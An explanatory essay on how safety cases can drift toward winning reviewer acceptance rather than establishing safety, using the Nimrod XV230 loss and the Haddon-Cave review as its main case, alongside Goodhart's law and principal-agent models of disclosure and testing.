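# When passing review becomes the goal of a safety case

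## What is a safety case, and how can acceptance become its goal?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have to produce one, and some AI developers now publish similar arguments about their models. The people who run the system should learn from the safety case where the dangers lie and whether they have dealt with them. A reviewer, usually a regulator or a customer, also has to find it convincing before the system can go into use. Acceptance starts to become the goal when authors write mainly for the reviewer.

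### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the guidance for British military flying, repeats this definition. It reduces the content of a case to five questions: what the system is, what could go wrong, how bad that would be, what has been or could be done about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

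Engineers usually divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a council wants to open a clifftop path to the public. Its *claim* is that walkers are acceptably safe from falling. Its *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support that claim: the path is the only way to the edge, a railing runs along its whole length, and the railing can hold a crowd leaning on it. The *evidence* is a survey showing where the railing runs and a load test on the posts. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, the engineers might have tested the posts on the day they were installed, and sea air might have been rusting the bolts ever since. The council can answer this defeater by testing again or replacing the bolts, but it might not think of the problem at all.

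Authors neglect the argument most often of these parts. Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York whose work the manual draws on heavily, observed that people tend to gather a lot of evidence without explaining how it relates to the safety requirements. For example, even a thorough load-test certificate doesn't show whether a child can walk round the end of the railing.

The safety case for a real aircraft or oil platform splits the top claim into sub-claims, each with its own argument and evidence. The full argument is hard to follow in prose, so many authors draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at York developed in the 1990s, shows the argument as a tree, with the main goal at the top, the strategies for meeting it below, and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

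A safety case is different from a safety case report. The case is the entire argument and its supporting material, which can be vast for a complex system and should change as the system does. The report summarises the case at one moment and points to the evidence. Reviewers mostly read the report, which can have every section filled in, signed and cross-referenced even when the argument is poor.

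### Who writes it, and what acceptance permits

The organisation that builds or runs the system, or a contractor working for it, normally writes the safety case. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official drawing mainly on British experience, explained in *Safety Cases* (2002) that whoever creates a risk should manage it, and that only the operator knows the installation well enough to do so. The regulator challenges the operator's analysis and can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings.

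Arrangements for reviewing safety cases differ by industry. The Ministry of Defence both creates the risks of military flying and regulates them, so it keeps its regulator organisationally separate from the people who write the cases. In air traffic control around 2001, large organisations approved their own safety cases under procedures the regulator had agreed to, and the regulator audited them. Smaller organisations sent their cases to the regulator.

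Acceptance is the reviewer's decision to sign off on the argument in a safety case. It allows an offshore operator to move towards production, so a great deal of money can depend on this one decision. Wilkinson explained that once the regulator accepts a case, the operator's own description of how it will run the facility becomes law, and running it any other way is an offence.

### Why Britain asked operators to argue for their own safety

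Before 1974, British workplace safety relied on separate sets of detailed rules for particular industries and machines, most of them written in reaction to accidents. In 1970 the government appointed Lord Robens to lead a review, which resulted in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set goals and largely left employers to decide how to meet them. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001) used the example of a cliff to explain how the two kinds of rule differ. A *prescriptive* rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge, while a *goal-based* rule requires that people do not fall off.

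They gave several reasons for preferring goals to rules. A company that has installed the one-metre rail has done all the law asks, so if somebody falls anyway, the fault appears to lie with the rule and its makers. Rules are also based on past experience, so they fit new technology poorly and are occasionally dangerous themselves. And they fix best practice as it stood when they were written, so they can prevent companies from adopting anything better.

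Prescriptive rules may sometimes have worked. Wilkinson, who favoured safety cases, cited detailed British rules on power presses that were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. He doubted that anyone had isolated the cause, and suspected that the rules would have achieved much less without active inspectors to enforce them.

The 1974 Act did not require safety cases. The nuclear industry already had them, under a 1965 licensing law. Chemical plants came next, after an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 killed 28 workers and a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive. From 1984 British chemical manufacturers had to write safety reports on their major hazards, but these requirements did not apply offshore.

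On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. According to the statement to Parliament in Hansard (1990), the Department of Energy had inspected the platform regularly and found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental. But the system paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety, and the company's senior managers were too easily satisfied that all was well. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, first recommended that the law require operators to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and new regulations followed in 1992.

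Cullen wanted safety cases mainly as a means by which "the operator demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and only secondarily to the regulator. Barrell (1992), who headed the new offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, agreed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the case was not primarily a tool for surveillance. Preparing it was worth the effort, Barrell argued, because it gave operators a better understanding of their own risks.

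There is some evidence that it did. Wilkinson thought the main benefit came from preparing a case, more than from the document. He described an operator that, while preparing a case for a 1970s platform, realised it had long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, where any failure would have had major consequences. The operator spent about £6 million fixing this. Another operator, expecting the regulations, moved its living quarters onto a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. These are a supporter's examples, and he gave no count of the operators who found nothing, but they show that a safety case can lead to major safety improvements when its authors are looking for problems.

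Cullen also insisted that the regulator formally accept each case. Barrell defended this on two grounds. First, chemical plants' reports only had to supply information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and it would be odd to demand a demonstration and then not judge it. Second, acceptance gave extra assurance to workers who were isolated at sea and could not easily escape.

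Both grounds seem reasonable, but together they require the author to convince the regulator that the system is safe, as well as to make it safe. Penny and colleagues draw this distinction in describing draft rules for air traffic software. The main safety objective was that the risks be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the operator has taken every precaution whose cost is not out of proportion to the risk. The regulator's objective, which they called "subtly different", was that arguments and evidence be available to *show* this. An author can work on either task, but only convincing the regulator leads to acceptance.

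### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered a similar problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets.

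The British economist Charles Goodhart stated this as a law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account reprinted in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he called it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and seemed surprised by how the social sciences had taken it up.

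The later, broader version that most people know is that any measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it "becomes a target". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was discussing examination results. Once everyone expects students to reach a certain grade, the grade distinguishes less between them. In her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, Strathern argued that audit "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". Audit is a closer parallel to safety cases than the money supply is, because an audit, like a safety review, depends on what an organisation writes about itself.

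Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart, and distinguish several ways such measures fail.

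### Acceptance as a proxy for safety

A reviewer cannot observe safety directly, especially in a system that has not yet run, so acceptance of the safety case is used as a proxy for safety. How reliable that proxy is depends partly on what the authors were trying to do.

Two engineers could write a safety case for the clifftop path in different ways. The first walks the path in winter, leans on the posts, finds the rusted bolts and keeps the path closed until they are replaced. She then writes up what she did, and the reviewer accepts her case. The second has an opening date to meet and a copy of the last case this reviewer accepted. He follows its layout, commissions the same load test on the posts nearest the car park, and answers all the reviewer's questions. The reviewer accepts his case too. If most engineers work like the first, acceptance is decent evidence that a path is safe, because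 the work that made the case convincing also made the path safer. That evidence gets weaker as more engineers work like the second.

The second engineer has not lied. Every sentence in his case may be true, and he may sincerely believe that the path is safe. Goodhart's law can apply without any cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrated this with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. Ring sales would then stop predicting births, although nobody had set out to fool the government. Similarly, a deadline, or a manager who only ever asks whether a safety case has passed, can make acceptance a worse sign of safety without anyone meaning to deceive. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who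 investigated the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006, said in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly, but should be "an aid to thinking, not an end in themselves". This is roughly the distinction between the two engineers.

The analogy with monetary targets is loose because a reviewer, unlike a statistic, can ask follow-up questions, visit the site, or refuse to accept the case. How easily an author can satisfy her on paper depends on how much she checks for herself, and Wilkinson reported that this varied. For new installations, regulators did a great deal of checking before acceptance, while in other cases they did much of it afterwards. They often found that practice did not match the document. Some well-run installations had poor safety cases, and some poorly run ones had cases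 that made them look better than they were. So acceptance was never a precise measure, even with an active regulator.

The reviewer may also have a stake in the result. Goodhart remarked that authorities that set a target often want to show they have met it, and so may be lenient about manipulation. A customer who needs an aircraft in service by a certain date could want the safety case approved as much as its author does.

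## What happened when the Nimrod safety case was written to be signed off?

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before, at a cost of more than £400,000 according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The safety case's list of hazards included a fire at the hot pipe that set off the explosion, and the project team had rated this hazard as tolerable.

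A Board of Inquiry spent seven months working out the most probable physical causes, although most of the wreckage had disappeared. After that, the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find out who was responsible and to look more broadly at how people compiled safety cases. He published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that October. In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

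### A hot pipe beside fuel

The Nimrod had a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. JPT's *Risk management* says the duct ran close to densely packed fuel pipes, through the bottom of a compartment where fuel could pool. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Both companies later became part of BAE Systems.

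Haddon-Cave thought that a tank had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that the fuel had run back along the fuselage, got into the compartment and ignited on the duct. His second candidate was a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between two pipes. In the overflow sequence, as the Military Aviation Authority points out, no part of the aircraft had failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that lit it both worked as designed, and the crew and mechanics had done their jobs correctly. An inspector comparing XV230 with its drawings could have passed it. Finding the danger required someone to ask whether the design itself was safe, which a safety case is supposed to make people do.

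According to FlightGlobal, the RAF confirmed that earlier flight testing had identified the risk of vented fuel reaching the hot pipe. The Board of Inquiry found that the ministry had failed for about two decades to fully recognise the risks of fuel leaks.

### How the safety case got its signatures

BAE Systems wrote the first two phases. In the first, it listed the hazards it had identified in a *hazard log*, which records how each hazard is classified and whether it has been resolved. In the second, it was supposed to deal with those hazards. When it handed the work over, 40% of them were still "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% were "unclassified". The fire hazard at the duct, H73 in the log, was both. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

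Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task properly and that the customer could sign it off. He also found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. Even an unfinished hazard log can show a customer where to look next. If the customer had known that four hazards in ten were open, it could have paid for the remaining work or restricted flying until the work was done.

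The independent adviser and the ministry's project team could have discovered this by reading the company's reports, which included the unfinished entries. The adviser, a defence technology company called QinetiQ, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The project team had left a relatively junior person to manage the safety case with too little supervision. It also signed off the work without reading the reports carefully or checking them in any other way.

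The independent check looked better on paper than it was. In a chapter of the Review called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave quoted a June 2003 progress report to the committee that oversaw airworthiness. George Baber, the group captain who led the project team, had signed it. According to the report, BAE Systems had filled the hazard log, the next phase was due to finish by the end of January 2004, and QinetiQ was the "Independent Safety Assessor". Yet Haddon-Cave found that the team had never properly appointed an independent adviser to audit the safety case, and that QinetiQ had never clarified its role. The committee was learning how far the paperwork had progressed, but very little about the risk of fire.

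After the handover, the project team went from reviewing the safety case to writing it. In the third phase, it had to rate the outstanding risks itself, and it rated H73 as "Tolerable". According to a BBC report copied into the pilots' forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, Baber told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and admitted that the grade should have been higher. Risk ratings usually combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is, so a low enough likelihood can make even the loss of an aircraft look tolerable. Baber said that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known then what it knew by the time of the inquest. Army Technology reported that he called it a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a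 hot-air pipe.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Meanwhile, auditors praised the project team. A preliminary report in February 2004 described its safety management system as "comprehensive and robust", though "probably expensive". Another audit, in September 2005, a year before the accident, found that most of the team's work adequately met the requirements for safety and airworthiness, and listed the management of the hazard log among the team's strengths. Haddon-Cave observed that audits in these years tended to concentrate on process and procedure. The team may well have kept the log in good order, but an auditor can confirm that without finding out whether the entries are true.

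It is harder to establish how much BAE Systems stood to gain from the signatures. Sign-off closed the task and spared the company from explaining to its customer why so much was unfinished. Money might also have mattered, but Haddon-Cave's summary does not connect the handover with a payment. An anonymous poster on the forum thread *Nimrod Information* claimed that the safety case won a bronze award in an innovation scheme run by BAE Systems' chairman. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, people inside the company regarded the safety case as a success.

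### The document and the aircraft

The Military Aviation Authority compared what the authors wrote about the compartment with the aircraft that crews were flying:

| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system reduces the danger from a fire in this zone. | The zone had neither detection nor suppression. |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only during engine start. | Crews routinely used the duct throughout flight, to supply the extra air conditioning. |
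| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside them. | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some sections had none. |
| A fuel coupling will leak about once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988. By 2006 there was a leak every fortnight. |

The last of these is wrong by a wide margin. Taken at face value, a rate of one leak every million flying hours means about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly day and night to produce one leak a fortnight. The figure might have been for a single coupling, and an aircraft has many, which would narrow the gap. But its authors said they had based it on in-service data, and the Military Aviation Authority judged from the same kind of data that the figure was far too optimistic.

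The safety case also did not account for the valve that released overflowing fuel being just in front of the compartment. Crews had already seen fuel come out of this valve during refuelling, and fuel on the outside of the fuselage was known to leak back in through joints and seals further aft.

The people writing the safety case could have corrected these mistakes simply by asking those who worked on the aircraft, but they didn't. A flight engineer could have told them when the duct was hot, and the mechanics who mended the leaks knew that they were common. People who operated the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base in Scotland, did not even know that the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal that gave full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that Haddon-Cave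 called the work "archaeological", because the writers dug up old design documents when they should have examined the aircraft afresh.

Crediting the aircraft with fire protection it did not have was probably the most damaging error, because a reader who believes a suppression system will put out a fire has less reason to ask how one might start. The Military Aviation Authority makes the same point about the people who wrote the safety case. FlightGlobal reported that XV230's crew did not realise at first how serious the fire was, because the aircraft lacked sufficient equipment to warn them. The insulation also mattered, because in the Board of Inquiry's most likely scenario, fuel reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation, according to a ministry release carried by wired-gov (2007).

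All of these errors made the Nimrod look safer than it was, but the list alone doesn't show that the authors slanted the facts to get the document through review. The Military Aviation Authority chose these errors because they bore on the accident, so a mistake that exaggerated the risk of fire would never have been included. The errors are also what one would expect from people who had not looked very hard.

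### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's explanation begins with a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying was real evidence, but it was weaker than it looked because the aircraft had changed during those years. The later modifications were the ones that kept the duct hot in flight and brought overflowing fuel near it. The record also included an accident in which the crew of another Nimrod, XW666, had to ditch after a series of failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire that nobody could put out.

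This belief can explain much of what went wrong even if nobody was aiming for acceptance. If the people writing the safety case were sure the aircraft was safe, travelling to Kinloss to question mechanics would have seemed pointless, and so would opening the reports to reviewers who were equally sure. People who are certain that an aircraft is safe may fill in a form about it carelessly even if nobody has to approve it.

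The wish for acceptance explains why BAE Systems' managers didn't tell the customer at the handover meetings that 40% of the hazards were still open, while confidence in the aircraft does not. If they had simply thought the open hazards were harmless, they could have disclosed the number and explained why it was nothing to worry about. Withholding it makes sense only if they expected it to delay the signature or bring more work. Both motives could easily have been present, since hiding unfinished work probably feels less serious to someone who is convinced that finishing it would change nothing.

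This part of the explanation depends on Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE Systems acted deliberately. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures, and apologised unreservedly for them. That is a serious admission, but a milder one than admitting that it had misled a customer.

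### Cuts and weak supervision

Haddon-Cave devoted a long chapter to the ministry. After a defence review in 1998, its logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while repeatedly reorganising itself. A former senior RAF officer told him that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 needed to be on top of their budgets. The November 2003 letter that gave Baber his responsibilities had 31 paragraphs, and his airworthiness duties were in the last.

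Haddon-Cave thought that these pressures partly explained the project team's failures but did not excuse them. Baber was supporting aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan, finding savings, and keeping an old fleet flying because its replacement was late. The officer in charge of the aircraft was busy negotiating support contracts. Baber also had conflicting duties, because as team leader he had to deliver on time and within budget, and as project engineer he had to protect safety. Ministry practice allowed qualified engineers to choose to hold both jobs. From 2002 to 2005 his immediate superiors were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of whom could realistically second-guess an engineer about airworthiness. Baber did show concern for airworthiness in December 2004, when others were discussing whether to abolish the committee that oversaw it and he successfully argued for keeping it.

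The ministry's aircraft reviews had once been much tougher. In the 1990s, the RAF's chief engineer personally cross-examined the officers responsible for each aircraft type, who had to justify its airworthiness. One official from that time recalled that "you would get skinned alive" if you did not know exactly what was happening to your fleet. The RAF abolished the chief engineer's post in 2000, and these reviews ended with it. Under the old system, Baber would probably have had to answer questions about the open hazards in person.

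Cuts and poor supervision best explain why the customer failed to catch the problem, since an overworked team has good reason to be relieved when a contractor reports that a large task is complete. They explain much less about BAE Systems, which was working under contract and was not subject to the ministry's reorganisations, or about QinetiQ, whose entire role was to check. The Nimrod case is therefore clear evidence that BAE Systems sought acceptance at one point, the handover, and that the reviewers made acceptance easy to get. The errors about the aircraft are weaker evidence, because complacency could have produced most of them.

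### Disputes over the Review

The argument continued after BAE Systems apologised. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the company as saying that the cause "will never finally be determined". Two weeks after publication, its chairman, Dick Olver, appeared to dismiss the findings when he took questions after a lecture on ethical leadership, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* by CAAT, an anti-arms campaign group.

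The company had a point about the physical cause, since nobody recovered enough wreckage to be certain where the fuel came from. But this uncertainty does little to defend the safety case. Haddon-Cave considered three possible sources of fuel and had no doubt about what ignited it. In all three, the fire began at the duct covered by H73, a hazard the safety case had left open and unclassified.

Campaigners have attacked the Review as too kind to the ministry's earlier leadership. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a campaigning website, objects that Haddon-Cave dated the decline of the airworthiness system to 1998 and disregarded audits and senior officials' evidence of earlier failures. In heated language, it accuses him of leaving the evidence out on purpose, which is hard to assess from outside. Some of his own material supports the objection about dates. A team that inspected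 the Nimrod force in 1997 and 1998 reported low manning, declining experience and poor morale, and noted that surveys over the previous two years had found the same. Officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A defence review published in the summer of 1998 could not have caused the problems this team found, although later cuts may have made them worse. Haddon-Cave also recorded that the RAF had lost more than half of its flight safety staff since a reorganisation in 1996. This is weaker evidence for an earlier date, because a large part of the loss came in 2002, when a joint unit for all three services replaced the RAF's own flight safety inspectorate.

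An earlier date would shift some of the blame to different people and mean that the ministry's ability to check a contractor's work was already declining years before BAE Systems started on the safety case. It would not change what happened in 2004, when two organisations signed for reports they had not properly read. The same website partly defends Baber, who at least commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. Work on it started in 2001, more than a year before the regulations that made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft.

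## Why does aiming at acceptance make a safety case less informative?

BAE Systems' managers kept quiet about open hazards that were already in the company's own log, so anyone who read the log could have discovered the omission. An author who wants a safety case approved takes less risk by not looking very hard for hazards in the first place. Economists have studied this sort of choice for decades, usually among teachers, builders or drug companies, and much of what they found applies to safety cases.

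### Effort moves to the rewarded task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

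In the simplest version of the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and finds an hour on either equally tiring. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, only time spent on that task earns extra money, so the worker drops the other. If there is no bonus, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that when a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measured part is also valuable. They thought this explained why home renovation contracts rarely reward the builder for finishing on time. The homeowner also wants care and good advice, which nobody can measure.

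Searching for hazards is mostly unmeasured work, because a reviewer sees the safety case but can't easily see how hard anyone looked. Offering the author a fixed wage wouldn't remove the incentive to neglect that search, since acceptance would still be worth money to the author.

The result changes if the two tasks help each other. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task has the same sign as

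B_m − B_u × (C_mu / C_uu)

Here B_m and B_u are what the employer gains from a little more of the measured and the unmeasured task. C_mu is how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C_uu is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C_mu is positive and the best bonus shrinks, possibly below zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C_mu is negative and a bonus for the measured task brings more of both.

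Lord Cullen hoped that operators would learn from writing their safety cases. They would do so only if understanding the platform and convincing the reviewer helped each other. This is plausible for a first safety case on a badly understood platform, like the one with the missing shutdown valves. It is less plausible once an author has a template and a copy of the last case that passed, because the author can then convince the reviewer without understanding much about the platform.

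### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer has nearly finished the safety case for a clifftop path and has a week to spare before the review. There is a 20% chance that the path has a serious hazard nobody has noticed, such as rusted bolts. He can spend the week *searching*, which has a 60% chance of finding the hazard if it exists, or *polishing*, which means tidying the diagrams and preparing answers to the questions this reviewer asked last time.

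The person writing the safety case wants the reviewer to accept it before the opening date. The chance of this is 0.9 if he polishes it and 0.8 if he doesn't. If he reports a hazard, the chance drops to 0.3, because the reviewer will want to see the repair and a new load test, and by then the date may have passed. Her request is reasonable, but reporting the hazard still makes him less likely to get the case accepted in time.

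Polishing therefore gives him a 0.90 chance of timely acceptance. If he searches, he finds a hazard with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and his overall chance is

0.12 × 0.3 + 0.88 × 0.8 = 0.74

Searching lowers his chance of reward by 16 percentage points. Assuming the council repairs whatever he reports, searching also cuts the chance that walkers face an unnoticed hazard from 20% to 8%, but his reward does not depend on that.

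So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches no hazards herself. Suppose instead that she catches any remaining hazard with probability *d*, and then rejects the case. The chance of acceptance is now 0.9 × (1 − 0.2*d*) with polishing and 0.036 + 0.8 × (0.88 − 0.08*d*) with searching. The table shows these chances and those for a more forgiving reviewer, who accepts a case with a reported and repaired hazard as readily as any other unpolished one.

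| How the engineer spends the week | Reviewer catches nothing | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Searching, if a reported hazard cuts acceptance to 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Searching, if a reported and repaired hazard leaves it at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

While reporting carries a penalty, searching is never worthwhile for him, because *d* would have to be above 1.38 and a probability can't exceed 1. With the forgiving reviewer, searching is worthwhile once *d* is above about 0.86, so she still has to catch more than six in seven of the hazards he leaves behind. Strict checking alone is therefore not enough. Even if she catches everything, searching is worthwhile for him only if he has at least a two-thirds chance of timely acceptance after reporting a hazard.

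The conclusion that searching is never worthwhile depends on the numbers chosen. If polishing had no effect and polished cases also passed at a rate of 0.8, searching would be worthwhile above a *d* of about 0.63, even with the penalty.

The engineer could also search and then hide a bad result. With a reviewer who catches nothing, this option raises the value of searching from 0.74 to 0.80. Polinsky and Shavell found the same effect in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), which models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Firms that may withhold their findings have more reason to investigate than firms that must disclose them, so they investigate more, but they publish only the good news. Customers lower their opinion of a silent firm only somewhat, because it might not have investigated. Polinsky and Shavell showed that either rule can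 be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news outweighs the hidden bad news.

In the clifftop example, the right to stay silent isn't enough to give the engineer a reason to search, because 0.80 is still less than 0.90. Polinsky and Shavell's firms profit from good news because they can prove to customers that a product is safe, but the engineer gets little credit for a week of searching that finds nothing, because on paper it looks much like a week in which nobody searched. If he finds the rust and quietly replaces the bolts, walkers are safer, but his chance is still no better than 0.80, and nobody responsible for the next path learns about the rust.

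Reporting a danger can hurt a laboratory because of how its rivals react, even if the reviewer does not penalise it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models AI laboratories that can warn others about a dangerous capability only once they have evidence of it. A warning helps defenders prepare, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, and a rival may speed up in response. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more from this pursuit, so they withhold reports more often.

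### When the applicant stops testing

An author could be diligent and honest and still leave the reviewer knowing less than she should. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant, such as a drug company, that pays for research and needs an evaluator's approval. The applicant gains the same amount from approval whether the drug is good or bad, while the evaluator gains only if it is good and loses if it is bad. All the results are public, so the applicant can choose only when to stop the research.

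If the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops doing research as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve, because further results could not improve its chances and might change her mind. If the early results are bad, it continues in the hope of better ones until the cost of continuing exceeds the expected gain.

Suppose that approving an unsafe system harms the evaluator nine times as much as approving a safe one benefits her. She will then approve once she is 90% sure that the system is safe. Everyone starts out 80% sure. If research is free and takes no time, the applicant's best strategy wins approval for every safe system and for 44% of the unsafe ones. One in ten approved systems is then unsafe, the highest share she will accept. On average, she is no better off than if she had rejected every application without reading it.

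The evaluator can do better by refusing to decide until she sees more evidence. The applicant then has to meet a higher standard, but it also gives up sooner when early results disappoint, because approval is further away and more expensive. Henry and Ottaviani found that the evaluator does best by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than she would insist on when deciding. When research is costly enough, their measure of total welfare is higher if the applicant keeps control. This lesson probably applies less to safety cases, since the owner of a finished oil platform can hardly abandon it the way a company abandons a drug. But the owner can still stop testing and spend the money on arguing for acceptance.

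In the model, the applicant tells the truth and the evaluator sees all the research. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcomes would be the same if the results were private but verifiable, as long as the evaluator could observe how long the research went on. A safety case reviewer often can't observe this. She may not know that the load test on the railing was the third attempt, or that the engineer chose to test the posts nearest the car park.

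*Persuasion Bias in Science* tested in a laboratory experiment what people do when they can choose their evidence in this way. Participants played researchers, who could use private information to pick a favourable sample, and evaluators, who decided whether to approve. The researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicted, and they always benefited from being able to. The evaluators' behaviour differed significantly from the theory's predictions, so real reviewers may not correct for selected evidence as well as the ones in economists' models do.

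### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These models all concern an author who responds to a reward, but acceptance can also become less informative for other reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which selecting or pushing for a proxy (M) breaks its connection with the true goal (G). Here G is a safe system and M is how convincing the safety case is.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Anyone who picks the highest values of M also picks cases where the noise was favourable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, if a ministry asks ten contractors for safety cases and picks the most convincing, the winner probably has a safer system than average, but also a better writer than average. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every imperfect measure has this effect. It is also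 the easiest form of Goodhart to allow for, because a reviewer who knows roughly how noisy safety cases are can discount them accordingly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when people push a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Failure rates in safety cases can mislead in a similar way. Engineers can test a claim that a valve fails once in a thousand uses, so among claims of this size a lower figure usually means a better valve. Few can test a claim of one failure in a billion. A figure that low mostly reflects the assumptions multiplied together to get it, and a reviewer who prefers it to one in a million may be rewarding bolder assumptions.

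A regulator can cause the problem by acting on the proxy directly, which is *causal* Goodhart. Suppose a regulator notices that the safest operators hold monthly meetings about hazards, and makes these meetings compulsory. The meetings were a sign that managers cared about safety, but requiring them does not make other managers care. Soon every safety case includes minutes of the meetings, and the minutes no longer help the regulator tell good operators from bad ones. This can happen even if operators do nothing more to gain acceptance than obey the rule.

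*Adversarial* Goodhart involves somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, the regulator creates the difference by attaching a reward to the measure. They write the agent's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric. This describes people who write safety cases well. An engineer who wants acceptance still wants the path to be safe, but he now has a second goal, which he can serve by closing an entry in the hazard log with a vague recommendation for further work. The word "adversarial" is misleading here, since he need not wish the reviewer any harm.

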